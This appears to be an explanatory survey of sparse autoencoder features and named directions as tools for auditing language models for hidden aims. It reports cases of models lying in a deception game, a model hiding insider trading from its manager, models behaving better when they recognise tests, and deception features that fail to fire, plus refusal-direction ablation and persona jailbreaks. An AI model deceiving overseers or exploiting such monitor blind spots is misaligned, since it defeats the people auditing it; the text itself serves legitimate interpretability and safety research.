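# Sparse autoencoder features and named directions as units for auditing language models

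## What is a feature, and why would an auditor want one?

A large language model produces its answers through long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers that is supposed to stand for one property of the text, such as "this passage mentions a bridge" or "this code contains an error". Researchers obtain features in two main ways. They can train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns thousands or millions of directions without labels, and then work out what each direction stands for. Or they can pick a concept, collect examples with and without it, and compute a direction that tells the two groups apart. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks.

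Much of the interest in features comes from people who want to run alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has undesired aims or hidden behaviours. An auditor can learn a good deal by questioning the model, but test prompts leave most of its possible behaviour unseen, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that purely behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. If an auditor could list the concepts active inside the model while it writes, a "deception" feature firing during a friendly answer would be a reason to investigate further.

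### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is almost always a transformer, a stack of layers that carries one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In large models, it contains thousands of numbers.

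The layers of a transformer add to this vector and never replace it. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

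and the stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. A vector built up as a sum invites the question of what it is a sum *of*.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of that vector, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the long middle vector is one neuron. The classic nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Since the ReLU acts on the entries one at a time, the individual neurons matter to the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream doesn't have one, because a programmer could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights around it, and have exactly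 the same model with different numbers in every position. A neuron might therefore mean something on its own, but there is no particular reason to expect that of a single position in the residual stream.

Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Some neurons in image models do, such as those that detect curves, but in language models this hope mostly failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They had another Claude model write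 an explanation of each unit and use it to predict when the unit would be active. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. Most of the features they sampled were also not simply copies of single neurons, since for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Evidence like this led much of the field to move from neurons to directions, though in late 2026 some researchers reopened the question and defended neurons.

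### Why directions, and why so many

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version holds that every concept works this way, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak version holds that only some concepts do. The evidence favours the weak version. Linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a single direction can change behaviour in a targeted way. But Barez and colleagues also collect many counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

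A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that fit grows exponentially with d if they may be *nearly* at right angles. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, others along slightly overlapping directions look slightly active too. Superposition would also produce polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, many features have to share each neuron.

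Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do this under the right conditions. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

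The same paper calls it very unclear what to generalise from this to real language models, and four years later Barez and colleagues still describe superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a small calculation. Their model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

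### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, then finding that list is a known problem called sparse dictionary learning. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied it in the 1990s using natural images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* both applied it to language models, using the SAE as an approximate method that needs little enough compute to handle billions of activations.

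An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here W and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and training sets all four. The function σ, often a ReLU, turns negative or small values into zero. The code z has one entry for each SAE feature and is normally much longer than x, but nearly all of its entries are zero on any given token. The columns of D are the feature directions, and the complete list of them is the dictionary. Whatever the sum fails to capture, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training looks for the W, D, b and c that minimise, on average over a large body of text,

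‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty on codes with many or large entries).

The squared error favors accurate reconstructions, the penalty favors codes with few active features, and λ sets their relative weight. The original SAEs use the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the code, which pushes every entry towards zero. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per token across a batch, so a complicated token can use more than k features and a simple one fewer. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets the entry to zero unless it exceeds that threshold.

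Penalising the number of active features would be more natural than using L1, but that number does not change when an entry changes slightly, so it cannot guide training that works by small adjustments. With L1, the SAE could nearly eliminate the penalty without changing its output by making all its code entries tiny and its directions very long. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one.

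This loss includes no term for meaning or for what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this. The SAE learns without using a feature's effect on the model's output, so that effect can serve as an independent check.

*Towards Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. Within eight months, Templeton and colleagues had trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Auditors no longer always have to train their own SAEs, because Gemma Scope 2, a public collection released in 2025, includes JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models.

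### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case of superposition fits on a sheet of paper. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colour: three colours, but only two dimensions in which to store them. Call the features red, green and blue, and give them directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

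The inner product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how far they point the same way. Each of these directions has inner product 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. An example SAE uses these three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with a ReLU for σ and both offsets at zero.

If only red is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the code is (1, 0, 0). The decoder recovers the original activation exactly from this code, even though three features share two dimensions.

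If red and green are active together, the activation is their sum, (½, √3/2), which is the exact opposite of blue. The inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two features are active in the code, but at half the correct size, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were active, so no encoder could recover them.

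How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If three features are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all tokens, the share is 57%. The approach therefore depends on sparsity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

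The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity does. For a network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as the sum of two terms. Each feature the network drops adds 1, and each ordered pair of features adds the square of its inner product. Three features at 120 degrees to each other form six ordered pairs that add 0.25 each, for a loss of 1.5. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of only 1, so the network does better to drop one. With a ReLU, and only one feature active at a time, the negative inner products become zeros, so keeping all three features gives a loss of 0, compared with 1 for dropping one.

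The L1 penalty causes a small error even in the easy case, where red alone is active. The SAE now has to minimise (1 − z)² + λz, and the best value of z is 1 − λ/2, not 1. Researchers call this underestimate of a feature's strength shrinkage. It is one reason for the move to TopK and similar designs, which don't penalise large entries.

### SAE features, named directions and underlying features

People use the word "feature" for several things, which causes confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper, lists individual neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits among the word's current meanings. Auditors need to distinguish three terms.

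An *SAE feature* is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, with a direction and a strength on each token. Two SAEs trained on the same model each have their own entries. A person or a model labels the feature with a short description after looking at where it is active. A *named direction* is a residual-stream direction that researchers build from labelled or contrasting examples of a concept they chose in advance. Both are objects that a researcher can store in a file. An *underlying feature* is a property that the model itself is hypothesized to represent, whether or not any tool has found it.

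Reports often treat finding a stored direction as if it confirmed the hypothesis. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not make it the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a "deception feature" may correspond to something the model really computes with, or it may be a useful fiction that helps people predict and steer the model. The paper argues that interpretability researchers often implicitly claim the first but demonstrate only the second. That criticism seems fair, and this would be a bad mistake to repeat in an audit report.

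### What an auditor needs from a unit

In outline, an auditor using features gives the model some prompts, lists the active features with their labels, and picks out those that should not be active on such prompts. The auditor then removes a suspicious feature's contribution from the activation (ablation), or adds more of its direction (steering), and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A finding holds up through these steps only if the unit meets four requirements.

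A feature needs a **correct label**. A label can be wrong because the feature fires where the concept is absent, or because it fails to fire where the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured the first error for four chosen features by having a Claude model grade roughly a thousand activations of each. Strong activations matched the label well, and weak ones less so. The second error was harder to measure, partly because it is hard to write unbiased test texts for an abstract concept. It is also more dangerous for an auditor, who could mistake a deception feature's failure to fire for an absence of deception.

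To be useful to an auditor, a feature must have **influence on behaviour**. A model can contain information that it makes little use of. In BERT, an older language model, a linear classifier can identify parts of speech from the model's internal activity with more than 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT's word predictions hardly suffered. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for SAE features in two Gemma 3 models. The features predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and changing the selected features shifted the model's preferences more than changing random ones did. But the model's answer seldom changed, and the direction of the effect was not stable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. Other features have had a striking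 influence, as when researchers amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model identified itself as the bridge.

An audit needs **repeatability**, meaning that a second auditor who trains a fresh SAE on the same model should find the same feature. Barez and colleagues report that training runs with different random starting points can produce substantially different dictionaries, and that frequent, clear-cut features recur more reliably than rare or context-specific ones. A hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger is likely to depend on rare or context-specific features.

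An auditor also needs **coverage**, meaning that the units together leave out little that matters. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their dictionary of 34 million had only about 12 million working features, because about 65% of its entries never fired in a test on 10 million tokens. A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no entry of its own, since several broader features can identify it jointly. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but an auditor who searches the labels for "New York City" will find nothing.

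### The idea of a true feature basis

Some researchers hope to find a true feature basis, which would be more than a useful set of units because it would be unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. It would be unique if no other set described the activations equally well, apart from reordering or rescaling the same units, and complete if it left out nothing the model represents. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the intuition behind indivisibility with "cat" and "car", which seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features.

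If an SAE found a true basis, an auditor would by definition have repeatability and coverage. The auditor would still need to name the units correctly and test each one's influence on a given behaviour.

The early results gave some reason for doubt. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary became two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest, so at least that unit did divide further. The strengths assigned to the three colours in the plane are also not unique. Their directions sum to zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same activation, and only a preference for short codes selects the first. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a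 hint of the former.

An auditor can do a fair amount of work without a complete set of features. If removing a feature reliably removes a bad behaviour, the auditor has learned something about that behaviour, even if another dictionary would have divided the same activations into different features. But an auditor who finds no suspicious feature needs a complete set to conclude that the model has no hidden aim.

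## How does an SAE feature get its label, and how often is the label wrong?

A dictionary can have millions of features, so a language model usually writes their labels. These labels have no single error rate, because the rate depends on which mistakes one counts and on how abstract the concept is. In a sample of features with high-scoring labels from one million-feature dictionary, about 6% stayed inactive on at least half of the new texts that resembled their own examples. Among features that researchers had picked out as signs of "reasoning", all 248 that went through the hardest test failed it.

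### From activating texts to a score

OpenAI researchers devised the basic labeling procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source, four-step version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features never fired on this sample, which leaves nothing to label them from.
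2. Show a second model, the explainer, some of the texts on which the feature fires. Here the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B. It received 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short description of the pattern.
3. Give the label to a third model, the scorer, along with other snippets. The feature fires on some of these and not on others, and the scorer has to predict which.
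4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

One feature, for example, fires on "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer labeled it as marking words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

Researchers use several versions of the third step. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation). In detection, the scorer only decides whether the feature fires in the snippet. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Detection and fuzzing are often scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on active and inactive snippets, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

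When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their texts, fuzzing scores matched their ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than labels by Llama, and both did about as well as labels by a human, so a weak label-writing model is probably not the main source of error. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels cost about $200 to write and about $6,800 to check by fuzzing.

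### What the strongest examples leave out

An explainer shown only the texts that activate a feature most strongly can give it too narrow a label. The pattern is clearest in those texts, but they are a small and unusual part of the feature's activity. For example, a feature's strongest activations might all be on texts about poisoning, while its many weaker ones also cover allergies, cleaning products and doses of medicine. The explainer would label this feature "poison", and an auditor who found it weakly active on a recipe with nuts would investigate a false alarm.

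Paulo and colleagues tested labels on examples from every tenth of a feature's activation range. Labels written from top examples were better at rejecting texts on which the feature was silent, but worse at recognising texts on which it fired, especially in the weakest tenths. Sampling the explainer's examples from the whole range helped, though it sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. Scoring that uses only the strongest examples misses these errors, because it tests the label on the same kind of text it was written from. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had already reported much lower scores on purely random fragments than on the usual mixture of top and random ones, but cautioned that small random samples make a label look worse than it is.

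### High scores without reading the label

A fuzzing test can also be passed without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The site cuts its active snippets to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, while language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

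Neuronpedia did not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If the marks in the inactive snippets were in random places, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule, which only counts the marks, does not depend on their positions and scores 0.969. The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely agreed with the ninth-token rule in the 16 cases per model where it was wrong. A score of 0.84 on such a test is therefore poor evidence that the labels are good, though Chen has not shown that they are bad.

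Chen also built a fairer test from ordinary text cut at random points. With the correct labels, a commercial model called Jev predicted the activations of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.331. With the labels shuffled among the features, the correlation fell to 0.013. So the labels carry some information about a feature's behaviour but leave most of it unpredicted. Even a good score may be weak evidence about the SAE itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a fully trained SAE with random baselines and found the baselines competitive on four standard measures.

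### Precision, recall and the silent feature

Precision and recall are the standard measures of the two ways a label can be wrong. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. *Recall* is the share of cases fitting the label in which the feature fires. Suppose an auditor already knows which of 10,000 answers from a model are deceptive, and checks a feature labelled "deception" against them. The counts in this example are invented.

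| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Feature silent | 155 | 9,795 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, so anyone who reads the 50 activations will accept the label. Recall is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, but readers can't discover this from the activations because the feature didn't activate on the 155 missed cases.

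Suppose an audit report states that the deception feature did not activate on a certain answer. The chance of deception across all answers is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Among answers where the feature did not activate, it is 155 in 9,950, or 1.6%. The lack of activation is therefore very little evidence that the answer is not deceptive, even though an activation would have raised the chance of deception from 2% to 90%.

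Checking more answers helps only if the feature's misses are independent. With a recall of 22.5%, a feature would then miss ten lies in a row about 8% of the time, so ten answers without an activation would be real evidence against lying. But misses tend to be systematic. If the feature activates on lies about money but not on lies about identity, checking ten identity lies instead of one won't make it more likely to activate.

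A label that is too broad produces this pattern. If a feature fires only on news stories about fraud and the explainer labels it "deception", every activation fits the label but the feature misses most deception. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that broad labels create an illusion of interpretability, and that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. That paper treats the label as a predictor of the feature, so it uses precision and recall the other way round from papers on detection. In its terms, an overly broad label has good recall and poor precision.

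In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated how often features fail to activate on texts that should activate them, without relying on labels to find those texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate their features with real examples and had people judge them without knowing which were which. The judges found 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable from the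 feature's known examples.

This 6% is probably a lower limit for an auditor's purposes. The test excluded 79% of the dictionary's features, including those too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens. It also compared each feature with its own examples, which is an easier test than comparing it with its label. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the instructions in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because the labels were too general. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause of missed cases is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" activates on a text but the general "maths" feature, which should also activate, does not.

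### "Reasoning" features that respond to words

Researchers sometimes name a feature by contrast instead of using an explainer. For example, they run texts with and without step-by-step reasoning through a model, and call the features that activate most differently between the two sets "reasoning features". But the sets also differ in vocabulary, because written-out reasoning often contains words like "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words.

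The study covered 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts, using six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In each configuration, it selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, as measured by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. For each feature, it then identified the tokens that activated the feature most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into the web text. The insertions were three single tokens, two pairs or one triple, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. Adding a few tokens such as "wait" doesn't turn web text into reasoning, so a feature that detects reasoning should hardly react.

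Inserting a few tokens made between 45% and 90% of the candidates more active, depending on the configuration. These figures count every statistically significant rise with a *d* of at least 0.2, a small effect, and use the best result among several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 configurations of the main experiment, the share of candidates with a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8) ranged from 23% to 66% and averaged about 44%. It was half or less in most of them.

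Ma and colleagues then searched for counterexamples to the candidates that did not react. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to propose what pattern a feature responds to, based on its activations. Gemini then wrote texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to keep the argument but remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on real reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way survived as a reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "The problem asks".

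The L1 penalty may explain part of this. Suppose the activation for a reasoning text has a component of size 1 along the direction for "wait" and another of the same overall size for the reasoning itself. Because one argument can take many forms, the reasoning component spreads over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 along each. With λ = 0.4, shrinkage reduces the size of every entry by λ/2 = 0.2 and sets smaller entries to zero. The "wait" component keeps 0.8 of its size, while on average less than 6% of the reasoning component's energy (the sum of its squared entries) survives. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their proof assumes a dictionary that already contains all the right directions, so it shows how a cue could crowd out the behaviour, but experiments are needed to show whether it did.

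"Reasoning" is a demanding label, and an opponent with ten attempts and access to the activations could probably find counterexamples to many simpler labels too. The study also doesn't rule out, as its authors say, that a model represents reasoning across many features at once. But an auditor who wants to rely on a single feature called "reasoning" or "scheming" is making the same kind of claim that failed in this study.

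### Deception features during a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for features labeled as deception that stay inactive while the model lies, the case that should worry an auditor most. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, giving the model a transcript of five finished rounds and the role of the Fascist faction's secret leader, who wins if elected president. In the sixth round, two players ask the model directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. They tested 38 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama, and every one lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the rate of lying varied. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

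They searched the automated labels in a dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google's SAE collection for its Gemma 2 models, for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The features that had failed to activate did no better on selected transcripts from an older experiment, in which a model acting as a stock trader hides its insider trading from its manager.

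The team also steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE from the company Goodfire and a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. Turning the deception features all the way down or all the way up did not make the model honest, although the same steering method did stop it from mentioning bananas. There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text, and amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie where it had been honest.

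DeLeeuw and colleagues rightly call their results preliminary. The paper gives no firing rates, so "most" cannot be converted into a recall figure. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly, which makes lying part of an assigned role, and a model that deceives its developers for its own reasons might differ internally. Still, the labelling procedure could explain why the features did not fire. The explainer labels features from ordinary text, where the clearest examples of deception are passages *about* deception. A player who falsely says "I am a Liberal" has written nothing about deceit. The labels on politics and news suggest that these features respond to text about deception, though the dictionary may also lack a feature for the act of lying.

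The same team had more success when it ignored the labels. Across 149 insider-trading prompts, the overall pattern of SAE activations separated the cases in which Llama made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These labels describe topics and formats, so the pattern may reflect the wording of the cases more than any intention to break the law.

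### Writing and testing better labels

Much of the work on better labels begins by making the tests harder. If a feature fires on texts about heart surgery and the inactive texts are all about football, the label "medicine" will pass. It fails only if the test includes medical texts on which the feature does not fire. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select such close negatives by their similarity to the activating sentences. They also split a label into components, so that it can describe a feature with several unrelated triggers, and revise it repeatedly through a tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the labels in their tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) applies the same idea with human judges, who see a label and two similar texts and pick the one that activates the feature. The judges did better with labels from the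 paper's own method than with the alternatives. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates the description from the feature's own representation.

A label can score badly because the feature has no clear meaning, because the explainer missed that meaning, or because the scorer misapplied a good label, and the score doesn't show which. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore adapted the existing tests to rate features without written labels, and compared the results with human ratings. An auditor can use these tests to tell whether a feature has a coherent meaning to label.

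A more accurate label would probably change "deception" to something like "news reports about misinformation", but the feature would still miss the same lies. An auditor who then searches the dictionary for a deception feature may find none. This is less convenient than finding one that doesn't fire, but much harder to mistake for evidence that the model isn't lying.

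## How are named directions built when the concept is chosen in advance?

An auditor who finds no working deception feature in a dictionary can build a direction for deception instead. The auditor collects texts in which the model deceives and texts in which it doesn't, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. Nobody has to guess a label afterwards, because the auditor chose the concept in advance. But the label is only accurate if the two sets differ in little besides deception.

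### Subtracting one average from another

At a given layer, the recipe is

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

where h is a residual-stream activation, often averaged over all the tokens of a response. The score of a new activation is h·v/‖v‖, its inner product with v divided by the length of v. Researchers monitor a model by computing this score while it writes, and they can also steer it with v.

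Suppose activations had only two entries, the first tracking flattery and the second cheerfulness. (Real entries have no such clear meanings.) Two flattering replies give (3, 4) and (5, 2), and two plain replies give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (4, 3) and (0, 0), so their difference, v, is (4, 3), which has length 5. A new reply at (5, 0), which flatters without being cheerful, scores 5 × 4/5 = 4. A reply at (0, 5), which is cheerful but doesn't flatter, scores 5 × 3/5 = 3. A threshold of 2.5 would flag both replies.

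The direction v includes cheerfulness because the flattering examples happened to be more cheerful than the plain ones. If the plain replies had been just as cheerful, with an average of (0, 3), v would have been (4, 0), and the two new replies would have scored 5 and 0. Differences in topic, length and vocabulary can affect v in the same way, so careful researchers use the same topics or questions for both sets. The "reasoning" features that Ma and colleagues tested came from a contrast without this control, since the reasoning texts also had their own vocabulary.

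A linear probe is a classifier trained to separate the labelled examples, which also yields a direction. In the flattery example, the two entries add up to 7 for both flattering replies and to 0 for both plain ones. The probe that separates the two groups by the widest margin therefore points along (1, 1), and gives cheerfulness as much weight as flattery. A difference of means uses only the two group averages, while a probe can also use variation within each group. This often makes the probe more accurate on similar texts, but also makes it easier for the probe to fit accidental patterns in the data.

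### Refusal and persona vectors

The best-known early direction of this kind was for refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that ablating a single direction was enough to suppress a model's refusals. A model could still have more than one direction whose removal has this effect. For example, if it refuses only when two signals, in directions at right angles to each other, add up to more than some threshold, removing either signal could stop the refusals.

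In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the method for personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words, and the resulting "persona vector" is again a difference of means. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait during a conversation, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) introduced by accident. Later researchers built ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found they could combine them to control several traits.

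The same score can be used to screen training data. If the responses in a fine-tuning set score higher on a sycophancy vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts, training on them would probably make the model more sycophantic. A developer could inspect the highest-scoring examples before training. If the vector is confounded, as with v = (4, 3), the developer would also throw out replies that are merely cheerful.

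### Distance from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the recipe to the whole character a chatbot plays by default. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor or ghost, with five different prompts per role. A judge model discarded answers that didn't take on the role, and the average activation over the rest became that role's vector. The Assistant Axis is the average activation on the model's ordinary answers to the same questions, minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles.

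The team also ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors alone, without specifying a concept in advance. This analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. This is good agreement for spaces with thousands of dimensions, although both directions come partly from the same role vectors.

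Lu and colleagues then tracked the score through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the score moved from the previous response. "Drift" may therefore be slightly misleading, since the score depends more on the latest message than on gradual change over the conversation.

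To test whether the score predicts harm, the team had Qwen and the other models answer a harmless question in a role, then gave them a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Answers at the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. At the other end, the role mattered a great deal. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A low score is therefore a reason for an auditor to read the conversation, but the auditor still has to judge whether it is harmful.

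The axis can also limit how far a model moves. With v scaled to length one, the team replaced each activation h by

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest score they allow. An activation that scores above τ stays as it is. If τ is 3 and an activation scores 2, the formula adds one unit of v. The team tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that work by assigning the model a persona. Applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, the cap cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. The team chose the layers and the value of τ by their results on these same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

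### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

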